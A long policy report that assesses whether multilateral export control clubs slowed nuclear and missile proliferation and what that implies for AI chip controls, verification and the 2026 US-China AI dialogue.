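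The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' lobby, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia belongs to the association, but Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says the company's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking (interview with MIT Technology Review, relayed in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster is an interested party, and he says Nvidia put nothing in writing. Nvidia's conduct is better evidence, since the company will now require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

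The Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Act by early November, though the administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign almost anything in that bill because he wants the military spending and the money for the Iran war. Congress was still considering the measure on 3 December.

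Even if it passes, the Act will remain a tool for denying access to chips. American firms would report to the American government on chips abroad, and China would learn nothing about data centres in Texas. A location check also doesn't show who is using a chip, so a Chinese developer could rent one that is in its licensed location. The Commerce Department addressed that gap separately with an interim rule on 16 November.

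A treaty could reuse the technology only if Chinese chips also had it and each side trusted the other's design. China already distrusts American chips. In July 2025, less than three months after the bill appeared, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in a chip made for the Chinese market.

### Secrets and delay

Critics' first objection to inspection is that it would expose secrets. The evidence that best distinguishes a forbidden training run from permitted work, such as network traffic and samples of the computation, is also what developers most want to hide from competitors. Armed forces use the same kinds of chip, and even a list of sites and chip counts would help an enemy plan cyberattacks or missile strikes.

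*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a small group of experts from each country, working under strict information security, carry out one kind of check that could leak chip designs. Another possible answer is a sealed monitoring device that reports only whether a site has broken the rules. This would protect the operator's secrets, but each government would distrust a device the other had built, so they would have to design and inspect it together. The secrecy objection is strongest against checks on workloads and much weaker against counting chips, which reveals far less.

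The other complaint is that arms control treaties have often taken years to negotiate, while AI developers now release new models within months of one another. Even the Chip Security Act, a domestic bill with support in both parties, was still not law a year and a half after its introduction. Advocates of a treaty can reply that slow negotiations are a reason to develop the methods early, since engineers can build and test a network tap without waiting for diplomats. Critics answer that governments can exchange warnings and testing methods immediately, without inspectors.

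### What the US-China dialogue had produced by December

The United States and China tried the informal approach in the autumn of 2026. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI in September, chaired by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed at the White House to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release (Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026)).

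Nobody could have drafted and ratified a treaty in that time. But in mid-November, about seven weeks after the summit, VOA reported that the channel was not yet operational either and that the two governments were relying on direct contact between senior officials.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. No written statement after the talks included this. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported more vaguely that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that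 neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The promise would be very hard to inspect, because an order that a person approved can look exactly like one that a machine issued alone.

The Commerce Department continued the policy of denial by issuing its rule on rented computing the day after the San Francisco Declaration. Bessent told CNBC that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

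The Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China-US AI dialogue takes the stage") that the governments had confirmed a second session for 27 November. Neither government appears to have published any result from it. In early December The Free Press Journal, citing the South China Morning Post, said the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear and that Bessent and He did not seem to have held a follow-up meeting on the subject in Shenzhen. Reuters expected Trump and Xi to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

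Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese government-linked institute on AI strategy, has suggested that the officials next agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents each side must report. A cap would need similar groundwork, starting with a shared definition of a training run and an agreed way of counting its operations. Neither appears in the public accounts of the dialogue.

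## Whether the clubs slowed the spread of nuclear weapons and missiles

The three views on chip controls rest partly on different readings of the clubs' record. The argument that informal coordination is enough depends on the clubs having held back at least some weapons programmes. People who want binding law or inspectors can point to Iraq, Pakistan and Iran, which bought much of what they needed abroad. Researchers have disagreed about this record for decades, mainly because nobody can observe how many countries would have built missiles or bombs if suppliers had never coordinated.

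### What an effect would look like

If a club works, fewer governments start weapons programmes and more abandon the ones they have. The programmes that continue take longer because engineers have to make parts they would otherwise buy. Buyers pay more, often through middlemen, or settle for inferior parts. Some suppliers leave the market.

The number of missile programmes is the easiest of these measures to count and the most misleading. Leonard Spector notes in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (2018) that the United States in several cases supported a state's admission to the MTCR only if it first gave up its Category I missiles, which can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Argentina ended its main missile project in 1990 and joined in 1993. South Africa gave up its programme in 1994 and joined the next year. Members would therefore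 have fewer missile programmes than non-members even if the regime had never stopped an export.

Comparing the years before and after 1987, when the MTCR began, is hard to interpret because much else changed in the regime's first decade. The Soviet Union collapsed, the Gulf War led to the disarming of Iraq, Argentina and South Africa joined the NPT, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons they had inherited. A state that has renounced nuclear warheads has much less use for rockets to carry them, so some missile programmes would probably have ended anyway.

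Lists of known proliferators have the opposite bias and make export controls look less effective than they were. SIPRI's *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls* observes that in the known cases of nuclear proliferation, states diverted technology that foreign suppliers had sold them for peaceful purposes, and it calls all of these cases export control failures. That is fair, but the list would omit any government that never started a weapons program because of the cost of doing without foreign parts. The political scientist Nicholas Miller made the same point about American sanctions in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), arguing that they look ineffective partly because Washington imposes them on the governments that the threat of sanctions failed to deter.

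### The case that missiles spread less than expected

Spector argues that the spread of missiles able to deliver weapons of mass destruction "has been suppressed to a remarkable degree". By his count, ten states had both such weapons and missiles above the Category I threshold in 2018: the nine nuclear powers and Syria, which had chemical weapons. A second group, including Iran, Saudi Arabia and South Korea, had the missiles but not the weapons, and most of the world had neither.

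He lists nine episodes widely regarded as successes for diplomacy based on the MTCR's standards, but says that outside events helped in virtually all of them. In his account, the regime gave diplomats an agreed standard that they could press on a government when a change of leadership or a safer neighbourhood made it willing to listen. This claim is more modest than saying that export refusals stopped the programmes, and it is easier to believe.

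One of Spector's nine episodes, China's decision in 1992 not to transfer its M-11 and M-9 missiles to Pakistan, looks doubtful. Aaron Karp writes in *Stemming the Spread of Missiles*, an assessment for the regime's twenty-fifth anniversary, that China supplied M-11s to Pakistan in 1992 and 1993 and only then appeared to withdraw from the trade.

Karp counts roughly a dozen countries that were actively considering intercontinental missiles in the late 1980s. Twenty-five years after the regime's founding, he could name four candidates: Iran, North Korea, India and, less certainly, Pakistan. He gives the regime some of the credit, along with the end of the Cold War and the decline of wars between states. The drop is large, but "considering" is a loose category, and analysts in the 1980s may have listed countries that would never have got far.

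Tyler Knox's *The State Of The Missile Technology Control Regime* (2017), from an undergraduate research programme at the University of Pennsylvania, is the most systematic attempt to count missiles. Knox compiled a dataset of all the ballistic missiles that countries held in May 2017 and traced their spread over time, globally and by region. He concluded that the regime had slowed the spread and kept new missile powers to fairly basic designs. He also found that imported missiles tended to lead to domestic development, and that some of the regime's own partners had undermined it.

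The dataset is much better for establishing which countries have missiles than why. It omits projects that governments cancelled before deploying anything, which may be the regime's greatest successes. The spread could also have slowed because most of the states that wanted simple missiles already had them, or because the Soviet Union, which sold more complete missiles than anyone else, no longer existed. Knox's finding about basic designs is stronger evidence that the regime worked, since those explanations account for it less easily. A buyer cut off from foreign engines and guidance systems would be stuck with older technology.

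A 1995 forecast by the US intelligence agencies provides a rough test of whether the MTCR slowed the spread of missiles. The agencies estimated that no country beyond the major declared nuclear powers would acquire a ballistic missile able to threaten the 48 contiguous states or Canada within 15 years. They assumed that the MTCR would remain a substantial barrier. In 1996 a panel under Robert Gates, a former director of the CIA, replied that the estimate had placed "too much of a burden" on a voluntary regime. The forecast held until its deadline in 2010, but by 2018 North Korea had demonstrated a missile with the range to reach the western United States. The panel could still be right that the estimate relied too heavily on the MTCR, because the forecast would also have come true if North Korea's engineers had been slow.

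### Condor II

Condor II, an Argentine rocket with a planned range of 800 to 1,000 kilometres, is the project most often cited as a success for the MTCR. Argentina described it as a satellite launcher, but according to Wyn Bowen's *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (1997), American intelligence revealed in July 1988 that the real aim was to provide Egypt and Iraq with 200 missiles each.

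The Condor II case at first embarrassed the regime. In the winter after the MTCR's founding, it emerged that numerous West European firms were supplying the missile project with technology and expertise, although several of their governments were members. Help also came from Sweden and Switzerland, which had not yet joined. The exports continued for more than a year despite the guidelines.

In September 1988 the partners held their first policy meeting and chose Condor II as a project to restrain. The United States pressed Italy and West Germany to tighten their export controls, and helped them do it. Argentina announced the end of the project in 1990. Bowen thinks it ended largely because of the partners' embargo and American diplomatic pressure.

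Waheguru Pal Singh Sidhu disagrees about the causes in *Looking Back*, an Arms Control Today article for the regime's twentieth anniversary. He thinks the embargo contributed to Argentina's decision, but that domestic political change and better relations in the region mattered at least as much. Egypt had other reasons to stop, including a "cold peace" with Israel and about $2 billion a year in American aid. Iraq left the project because it had started an ambitious missile programme of its own, which took a war and years of UN inspections to dismantle.

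Condor II is still the best evidence that export refusals mattered, because we can trace how they led to its cancellation. The project depended on a limited number of European firms, and it ended within two years of their governments cutting it off. But the refusals affected the three partners differently. Argentina gave up this kind of missile. Iraq, the most determined customer, still wanted missiles and switched to modifying the Soviet Scuds it already had, which it fired at American forces and their allies in 1991.

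### Brazil, South Africa and Libya

Other cancelled programmes have similarly mixed causes. The table puts together the accounts of Bowen, Karp, Sidhu and Spector.

| | What it gave up | Joined the MTCR | What the regime contributed | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Two missile programmes, early 1990s | 1995 | An embargo on parts for its missiles and its space launcher | Domestic political change, a safer region, the offer of American help with space launches |
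| South Africa | A ballistic missile and the related space launcher, 1994 | 1995 | Israel, under American pressure, ended its missile work with South Africa | Domestic political change, a safer region, the poor economics of space launches |
| Libya | Category I missiles, by an agreement of 2003 | Never | A standard for deciding which missiles had to go | Domestic political change, a wider deal with the US and the UK |
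| Taiwan | A space launcher that could have served as a missile, 1990 | Never | American officials argued against the project | The poor economics of space launches |

Brazil is the case closest to Condor II, because by January 1993 the embargo had considerably restricted its access to technology for its launcher and missiles. But Brazil joined the club only after it had won access to American technical help with its space programme. Suppliers could offer that access because they had been withholding it, so the embargo worked partly by giving them something to bargain with.

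The economic argument came from a study that the Pentagon commissioned from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Using Brazil as its example, the study found that a country starting a launch industry would not recover its development costs. American officials used this finding to persuade other governments. In South Africa's case, they could also point out that proven rockets already dominated the launch market. This was diplomacy by members of the regime, but it didn't depend on refusing exports.

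Libya is the weakest of the four as evidence that the MTCR worked. Its 2003 agreement also covered nuclear and chemical programmes, and the government had not fully carried out the missile part when it fell in 2011.

### Suppliers who stopped selling

Joshua Pollack (2011) assessed four policies for limiting the spread of missiles and judged export-control diplomacy, including the MTCR, "partly effective", based on evidence about sellers. The Soviet Union, China and North Korea were the main sellers of ballistic missiles in the late 1980s. Within a few years Moscow and Beijing had agreed to restraints, and Argentina had agreed to stay out of the trade. North Korea, which began exporting in 1987, has never accepted any limits.

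This is better evidence than a count of programmes, because Moscow and Beijing largely stopped selling complete missiles. Sales of parts continued, however. China promised to halt missile exports in 1992, 1994, 1998 and 2000, and Spector describes repeated American sanctions, most recently in 2017, on Chinese firms that went on supplying Iran and North Korea. American officials mostly blamed these sales on weak enforcement in a huge economy. Karp reports an analysis that found North Korea still depended on Russian supplies for the missiles it was selling. If so, he writes, Russia's compliance "looks dubious or its law enforcement comical".

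North Korea sold Scuds and production equipment to Iran and Syria, and the MTCR could not stop the sales. Bowen explains that the partners had little leverage over a country that was already under a comprehensive embargo and needed the money. Even so, North Korea's missile exports had fallen to very few by the early 2000s, before the United States and others began organised interception of shipments in May 2003.

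Pollack attributes most of the decline in North Korea's missile sales to pressure on the buyers. Egypt, Pakistan, the United Arab Emirates and Yemen, all friendly to Washington to varying degrees, appear to have quietly ended their dealings. Pressure failed with Iran and Syria, which moved from buying missiles from North Korea to developing new ones with it. He concludes that the most effective policies were the clubs' efforts to limit supply and individual governments' efforts to reduce demand.

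The MTCR's 300-kilometre threshold also seems to have affected what sellers offered. Russia, a member since 1995, and India jointly developed the BrahMos cruise missile with a stated range of 290 kilometres, a figure engineers would hardly have chosen without the rule. The constraint was slight and lasted only until India joined the regime in 2016, after which the two countries extended the missile's range.

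### The case against the regime

Sidhu calls the MTCR's achievements in limiting weapons of mass destruction "minimal at best and dubious at worst". He grants that it coordinated the policies of Western supplier countries reasonably well, but firms in those countries often ignored the policies. The dossier on its weapons programmes that Iraq gave the UN Security Council in December 2002 listed nine American companies, seven British and one French among its suppliers of missile technology. Some of those sales may have predated the MTCR.

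Sidhu also argues that the controls encouraged the programmes they were meant to slow. Indian officials justified their missile programme partly by the need to make critical components at home because of foreign embargoes. Sidhu adds that Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested new missiles between 1987 and 1993. The official justification is evidence that controls gave Indian engineers an argument for more money. The tests are much weaker evidence that controls encouraged the programmes, since a missile tested in 1988 was in development well before the regime was announced in April 1987.

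India is also an unusually clear example of delay. In 1990 the Russian space agency agreed to sell India cryogenic rocket engines, which burn supercooled liquid fuel, and the technology to make them. Washington objected under the MTCR's rules and imposed sanctions, and in 1993 Russia agreed to sell the engines without the production technology. India then had to develop its own, and first flew one successfully in January 2014. The controls caused a delay of many years, but mostly to the civilian space programme rather than the missile programme they were aimed at. Cryogenic fuel boils away and cannot be stored in a missile that has to be ready to launch, so India's military missiles, which burn other fuels, went ahead.

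Spector acknowledges five serious setbacks, in Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and India, all of which expanded their missile forces from outside the regime. Analysts disagree about how much foreign supply still matters to the most advanced of them. Karp cites the Israeli missile expert Uzi Rubin, who thinks that Iran's own industry can now make progress whatever exporters do, and that imports only speed it up. Renaud Chatelus, in *Limiting the Proliferation of WMD Means of Delivery*, writes that countries typically start with imported technology and move towards self-sufficiency, but that even Pakistan and North Korea still run into bottlenecks where controls are useful.

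The record on cruise missiles and drones is worse. According to Alberque and Wright, only three states had cruise missiles in 1987, but 23 states and one armed group had them by 2021. The first figure must leave out anti-ship missiles, because Argentina sank British ships with French Exocets in 1982. But a narrower definition does not change the direction of the trend.

The MTCR covers cruise missiles, but Pollack says that governments never had a consistent will to control them. The partners used them in their own wars from 1991 on, and many of the parts are common in civilian aircraft. Some of the regime's successes against ballistic missiles look smaller because Taiwan and South Korea gave up ballistic missile programmes and then built advanced cruise missiles. If a state can replace a tightly controlled weapon with a loosely controlled one, a fall in the number of the first kind overstates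 how much the controls limited what the state can do.

Drones have spread too. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes missiles and drones as "widely available weapons of choice" and calls for an end to the presumption against selling them. The United States again loosened how it applies the rules in September 2025.

### Iraq and the Khan network

The nuclear record, unlike the missile record, shows what happened when suppliers had guidelines but no forum for discussing new purchases, because the NSG did not meet between 1978 and 1991. As early as 1976, British officials knew that Pakistan was buying dual-use goods that nobody controlled. They took several years to arrange controls with other suppliers one item at a time, and Pakistan built its enrichment plant in the meantime.

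Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A gas centrifuge does this by spinning uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope collects near the wall. Iraq began a centrifuge programme in 1987, during the NSG's long gap. ExportControls.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* says the Iraqis started with an old, unclassified American design, and that by early 1988 they were struggling to make the parts and run the test machines. H+H, a German firm, became one of their most important contacts.

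Iraq's experience can support either side. German controls failed to stop an exporter from helping its secret weapons programme. But Iraq needed that help because a published design and its own workshops had not been enough. If suppliers had refused, Iraq would at least have lost time, though the 1991 war ended the programme before anyone could find out how much.

The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan had worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to the European enrichment consortium, and he took its centrifuge designs home. He later turned Pakistan's purchasing network into a sales network, and in early 2004 he admitted running a ring that had supplied centrifuges to at least three nations, according to Electricity Forum's *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb*. Iran, Libya and North Korea were customers.

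The network got around the NSG by making parts in countries outside it. In October 2003 Western governments diverted a German-owned ship, the BBC China, which was carrying centrifuge components from a factory in Malaysia to Libya. No NSG member had issued or refused a licence for those parts. The interception relied on intelligence, and a list of controlled goods would not have led anyone to the ship.

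The customers made slow progress. Libya never had a working enrichment plant. Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* reports that although Iran's first blueprints and components came from abroad, its programme had been under way in secret for more than 15 years when the government confirmed in February 2003 that it was building two plants. Export controls may have caused part of the delay by forcing Iran to buy secretly and in small lots, but so may Iran's eight-year war with Iraq and the need to hide the programme.

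### Kemp's challenge

R. Scott Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) is the most direct attack on controls over nuclear technology. Kemp, who teaches nuclear engineering at MIT and once advised the State Department, argues that ordinary manufacturing has improved enough for nearly all states to build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign assistance or materials that exporters could control. A centrifuge plant is also very hard to detect, so a state could build one in secret.

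He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that he studied the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He also used declassified American and British government studies. His main result, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), is that 14 countries acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources". In his view, technology stopped being a real barrier during the 1970s and 1980s, roughly when the NSG was getting started.

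Long before, a contractor for the US Atomic Energy Commission had similarly concluded that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a small centrifuge plant, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*. The contractor added that such a country would need help from more experienced ones to build it quickly.

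That qualification matters because Kemp's argument is weakest in explaining why Pakistan, Iran and Libya all used foreign designs or parts. If nearly any state could build a centrifuge alone, these three took a considerable risk of exposure for help they did not need. Presumably they expected foreign help to save years. Controls may therefore slow a centrifuge programme, as their defenders claim, even if they cannot prevent one, as Kemp claims.

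His sample also includes only countries that ran centrifuge programmes, so it would leave out any government that gave up the idea because it couldn't buy the parts. He can show that many countries managed with few resources, but not how many gave up before starting.

Kemp doesn't call for an end to export controls. He thinks they still restrict more powerful centrifuges and other routes to a bomb, and that they can add to the difficulties of badly organised states such as Libya and perhaps Iraq. The restriction on better machines can be put in numbers. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. Making 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, roughly enough for a bomb, takes about 4,800 units if the plant starts with natural uranium and leaves 0.3 per cent of uranium-235 in the waste. Suppose a state has 2,000 centrifuges (the outputs are round figures for illustration):

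| | Output of each machine per year | Time to enrich enough for one bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple machine with an aluminium rotor | 1 unit | 2.4 years |
| Advanced machine with a rotor of maraging steel or carbon fibre | 5 units | About 6 months |

Suppliers control both of the stronger materials. Denying them would delay this state's first bomb by almost two years, or force it to build and hide 10,000 simple machines instead of 2,000. Either would give inspectors and diplomats a better chance, but would not stop a government that was prepared to wait.

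Kemp proposes reducing the threats that make states want nuclear weapons and the prestige they hope to gain from them. He points out that most countries able to build the bomb, including Italy and Sweden, have not done so. This strongly suggests that there are few nuclear powers more because states chose not to build the bomb than because they were denied the means. Denial may still have influenced that choice, since a government can more easily turn down a project that would take fifteen years and could be exposed at any time.

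### What statistical studies add

Researchers have also tried to separate the causes with statistics. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) compared countries year by year over the second half of the twentieth century. It found that those receiving sensitive nuclear assistance were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, even after allowing for their industrial capacity and the threats they faced. Kroenig defined such assistance as help with bomb design, transfers of weapon-grade material, or help building plants to enrich uranium or separate plutonium. The finding supports the NSG's premise that supply matters, but it does not measure how the NSG's guidelines affected supply.

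Kroenig's result also rests on very few cases, because only ten states have built nuclear weapons. Suppliers don't choose whom to help at random, and a state that is already serious about a bomb looks harder for help. Alexander Montgomery has since argued that foreign assistance often did little to speed up weapons programmes and sometimes hindered them. Libya fits his argument better than Kroenig's, because it bought a great deal but assembled very little.

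Economists have studied the clubs' effect on overall trade, but not on trade in the goods the clubs control. *Multilateral Export Control Regimes and Aggregate Exports* uses a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as the size of their economies and the distance between them. It finds that from 1965 to 2010, members of the same club traded considerably more with each other than the model would otherwise predict. The increase varied between clubs and was comparable to the effect of a preferential trade agreement.

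A plausible reason is that exporters can ship sensitive goods more freely to a partner whose controls they trust. Karp makes this claim about the MTCR, whose members found other high-technology trade easier. But the figures cover all exports, from wheat to aircraft, and countries that join clubs together tend to be friendly and growing closer anyway. The figures also don't show how the clubs affected outsiders, whom the controls are meant to affect. *Assessing the Economic Impact of Adopting Strategic Trade Controls* (Jones and Karreth, 2010) examines a different question, whether dual-use controls slow the growth of the countries that adopt them.

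The main obstacle to a better study is that customs records classify trade by tariff codes, which are much broader than the entries on a control list. One code can cover both a controlled vacuum pump and dozens of ordinary ones. The licensing records that would distinguish them are confidential.

### How far the evidence goes

The cases support the claim that the clubs delayed and raised the cost of programmes that relied on a few foreign suppliers and had little domestic industry behind them, such as Condor II and Brazil's missiles. There is much less evidence that the clubs stopped programmes altogether. Governments that gave up for good had usually also changed leaders, lost an enemy or received a better offer, and Iraq kept going until a war stopped it. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the average delay, but delays in the nuclear cases probably ranged from a few months to a decade.

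Better data could narrow that range. The most useful would be the refusal notices that participants send one another, released after twenty or thirty years and matched with what inspectors later found in Iraq and Libya. Researchers could then see how often a refused buyer got the same item elsewhere, how long it took and what it paid. They could use the Khan network's purchase records to answer the same questions for a seller that the clubs never licensed.

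The clubs' lists also allow a natural comparison between listed goods and similar unlisted ones. In 1992 the NSG added dozens of dual-use categories to its controls at once. If prices and delivery times then rose for those goods but not for similar goods left off the list, the difference would be a fair estimate of the list's effect. Making the comparison would require firms' order books from before and after 1992, and the governments that could ask for them have had little reason to.

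## What enforced the guidelines: inspectors, sanctions and national law

Export refusals delayed some weapons programmes, but the clubs may not deserve all the credit. International inspectors checked the nuclear club's buyers, and an American law punished foreign firms that sold missile parts. The UN Security Council ordered every state to control its exports, and participating governments could prosecute their own smugglers. If these measures caused most of the delay, the clubs' record is weak evidence that an informal arrangement could hold back AI chips. Some clubs had much more of this support than others, which gives some basis for comparing them.

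### The nuclear club's borrowed inspectors

Suppose a French company wants to sell a power reactor to a country without nuclear weapons. Under the NSG's condition of supply, French officials should approve the sale only if the buyer has an agreement with the IAEA that places all its nuclear activities under safeguards. Nearly every such country has one, because the NPT requires its parties to conclude one. The buyer's government must account for its nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors visit its plants to measure the material and compare it with the accounts. If they find a breach, the agency's Board of Governors can report the country to the Security Council. France can rely on these inspections, so it doesn't need to hire its own inspectors or negotiate access for them.

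The arrangement also strengthens the treaty. The NPT requires safeguards only on the goods that a party exports and on nuclear material made with them. A country that had never signed could therefore import a safeguarded reactor and run a weapons programme elsewhere without any inspection. The NSG closed that gap in 1992, giving reluctant governments a commercial reason to admit the treaty's inspectors. By the group's own account, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints, the idea came from a committee of the 1990 NPT review conference. The conference ended without a final declaration, but the suppliers adopted the committee's recommendation.

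The suppliers rely on the IAEA's judgement as well as its inspections. In 2005 they agreed on a procedure by which each supplier could decide to suspend sales to a country in breach of its safeguards agreement. They also said that suppliers and buyers should plan other checks in case the IAEA could no longer do its work. The 2011 criteria for enrichment and reprocessing, as reproduced by the Turkish research centre EDAM (2012), rule out a buyer that the IAEA's secretariat has reported to its Board as being in breach. The NSG has in effect let an independent body judge buyers, but it has never let anyone judge the suppliers.

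Inspectors alone did not make the controls work. They track nuclear material, so they have no routine reason to visit a factory that has bought vacuum pumps from the dual-use list. Iraq had accepted binding safeguards on all its nuclear activities, but in the 1980s inspectors checked the sites it declared without discovering its hidden programme. The remedy included both the non-binding dual-use list and, from 1997, the Additional Protocol.

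The missile club never had an inspectorate to rely on. According to Bowen, some analysts blamed its early trouble over the Argentine Condor II rocket on the lack of an agency like the IAEA. He thinks such an intrusive body was never a realistic option, because the partners had negotiated the regime in secret as a voluntary arrangement. The US Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Control Regimes* nevertheless reports a general view that the regime helped to block several missile programmes, though not North Korea's or Iran's.

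### The missile sanctions law of 1990

Congress tried to provide the enforcement that the guidelines lacked. Members were angry that companies from partner countries had equipped Condor II, and in November 1990 they passed a law that made sanctions mandatory. The George H. W. Bush administration had resisted because it wanted to weigh missile sales against trade and its other interests abroad.

Under the U.S. Code's *Transfers of missile equipment or technology by foreign persons*, the president must act on finding that a foreign company or individual has knowingly traded in goods on the MTCR's annex. The trade must also have contributed to missiles in a country that does not adhere to the regime. Conspiring in such a sale or helping it along counts too. The penalties depend on the goods:

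| What the president finds | What the seller loses | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Trade in Category II items | US government contracts for missile technology, and licences to receive it from America | Two years |
| Trade in Category I items | All US government contracts, and licences for anything on the American arms list | At least two years |
| Trade of either kind that contributed substantially to a missile programme | The right to sell its products in the United States as well | At least two years |

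The president can waive the sanctions if he judges the waiver essential to national security, but must give congressional committees 45 working days' notice.

The largest exemption covers sales that an adherent's own laws authorise, unless the seller got the authorisation by fraud. An Italian firm could therefore lose its American business for smuggling guidance parts out of Italy, but not for exporting them under an Italian licence. Even the smuggler could escape sanctions if Italy prosecuted it to Washington's satisfaction, which gave governments a reason to enforce their own laws. Bowen explains that Congress accepted the exemption because of worries about the law's reach into other countries. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear, Biological, Chemical, and Missile Proliferation Sanctions* (2010) describes one exception, for state-controlled sellers in former Soviet countries whose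 governments knowingly broke the guidelines. Otherwise the law did nothing about an adherent that interpreted the guidelines loosely.

The Bush administration had opposed the law but used it to win promises from suppliers outside the regime. Israel was the clearest success. It agreed to follow the guidelines after Washington threatened sanctions on the Israeli companies that were helping South Africa with a rocket, and threatened the defence trade of other Israeli firms. Washington also imposed two years of sanctions on South Africa's state arms company, which had received the technology. But Israel depended on American arms for its military edge over its neighbours, so the threat to the wider defence trade may have mattered more than the statute.

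Russia was less responsive. The sanctions over its sale of cryogenic engines to India produced no concrete result in the last months of Bush's presidency. Clinton's officials continued to offer Russia access to the commercial satellite-launch market and a part in the international space station in return for restraint. Within six months Russia agreed to withhold the technology for making the engines. Bowen also reports a later claim that Russia went on transferring technology to India and completed 60 to 80 per cent of the deal, which would mean it withheld less than it had agreed to.

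The United States repeatedly imposed sanctions over Chinese missile exports and twice lifted them as China made more exact promises, but the trade in parts went on. In 1992 it lifted sanctions over M-11 missile technology for Pakistan, partly in exchange for a written Chinese promise to observe the guidelines. In 1994 it lifted another set, and China promised not to export missiles that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, regardless of their advertised range. According to reports in 1996, China was helping Pakistan to build a factory for the M-11. In September 2001 the State Department imposed sanctions again, on the China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation and Pakistan's National Development Complex, according to a note in OFAC's *Arms Export Control Act* (2002), a copy of the statute kept by the US Treasury's sanctions office.

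Against North Korea, which had no American business to lose, the sanctions achieved nothing that Bowen could find.

Argentina gave up Condor II in 1990, the year Congress passed the law, so the law contributed little to the best example of export refusals working.

### Criminal law and Resolution 1540

An exporter can go to prison for breaching a guideline that binds no government, because each participant writes the guideline into its own export law. In the United States, the maximum penalty for a wilful violation of the arms export law rose from a $100,000 fine and two years in prison before 1985 to $1 million and 20 years by 2010. Every club's guidelines are backed by national law, which is the only means of enforcement that acts directly on the people shipping the goods. But a prosecutor needs a law that covers the goods, and the Khan network put its centrifuge factory in Malaysia, which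 had no adequate one.

The Security Council addressed that weakness with Resolution 1540 in April 2004. It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the resolution binds all UN members, including the many that belong to no club. As Hibbs explains in *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group*, every state must have laws against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, make it a crime for private actors to take part, and report to the UN on what it has done. States must also control exports and end users. The resolution doesn't name the clubs, but it defines the materials to be controlled partly as those covered by "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements", so the clubs' lists are the obvious place for a government to start. Malaysia passed a comprehensive export control law in 2010.

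The resolution has less force than its legal status suggests. A committee collects national reports and offers help, but it has no inspectors and cannot punish anyone. The resolution targets traffickers and doesn't tell a government which licences to refuse. States in the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, have criticised it. Some of them now lobby contacts inside the NSG over lists they had no part in writing. The resolution dates from 2004, so it cannot explain what happened to missile programmes in the 1990s.

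The Council has gone further against particular buyers. Its resolutions on North Korea prohibit the supply of anything on the NSG's lists, so those otherwise voluntary lists are binding on every country for exports to North Korea.

### How little stood behind Wassenaar

Wassenaar's goods fall mostly outside these arrangements. Resolution 1540 covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery, but not tanks or machine tools. The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, regulates its parties' exports of conventional arms but not of dual-use goods. The United States never ratified it, and Russia never signed it. An American sanctions law on trade with Iran, North Korea and Syria does refer to Wassenaar's lists. For every other buyer, enforcement depends on national law, including the European Union's dual-use regulation in its member states.

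| | NSG | MTCR | Wassenaar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding treaty on the goods | NPT | None | Arms Trade Treaty, for arms only and without the US or Russia |
| Inspectors at the buyer's sites | IAEA, for nuclear material | None | None |
| American sanctions | Cut-offs of aid since the 1970s, and further penalties since 1994 | The 1990 law | Only for trade with three countries |
| Security Council | Resolution 1540, and bans on supplying North Korea | Resolution 1540 | Arms embargoes on particular countries |
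| National criminal law | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Comparing the three clubs' results would be useful, but nobody has measured Wassenaar's effect. Wassenaar also has the loosest rules of the three, so a poor record could result from either those rules or the missing support.

### When a powerful participant wanted an exception

All these measures apply to buyers, smugglers and outsiders. A participating government that wants to make a forbidden sale itself faces only its partners' objections. Four cases show how much effect those objections have.

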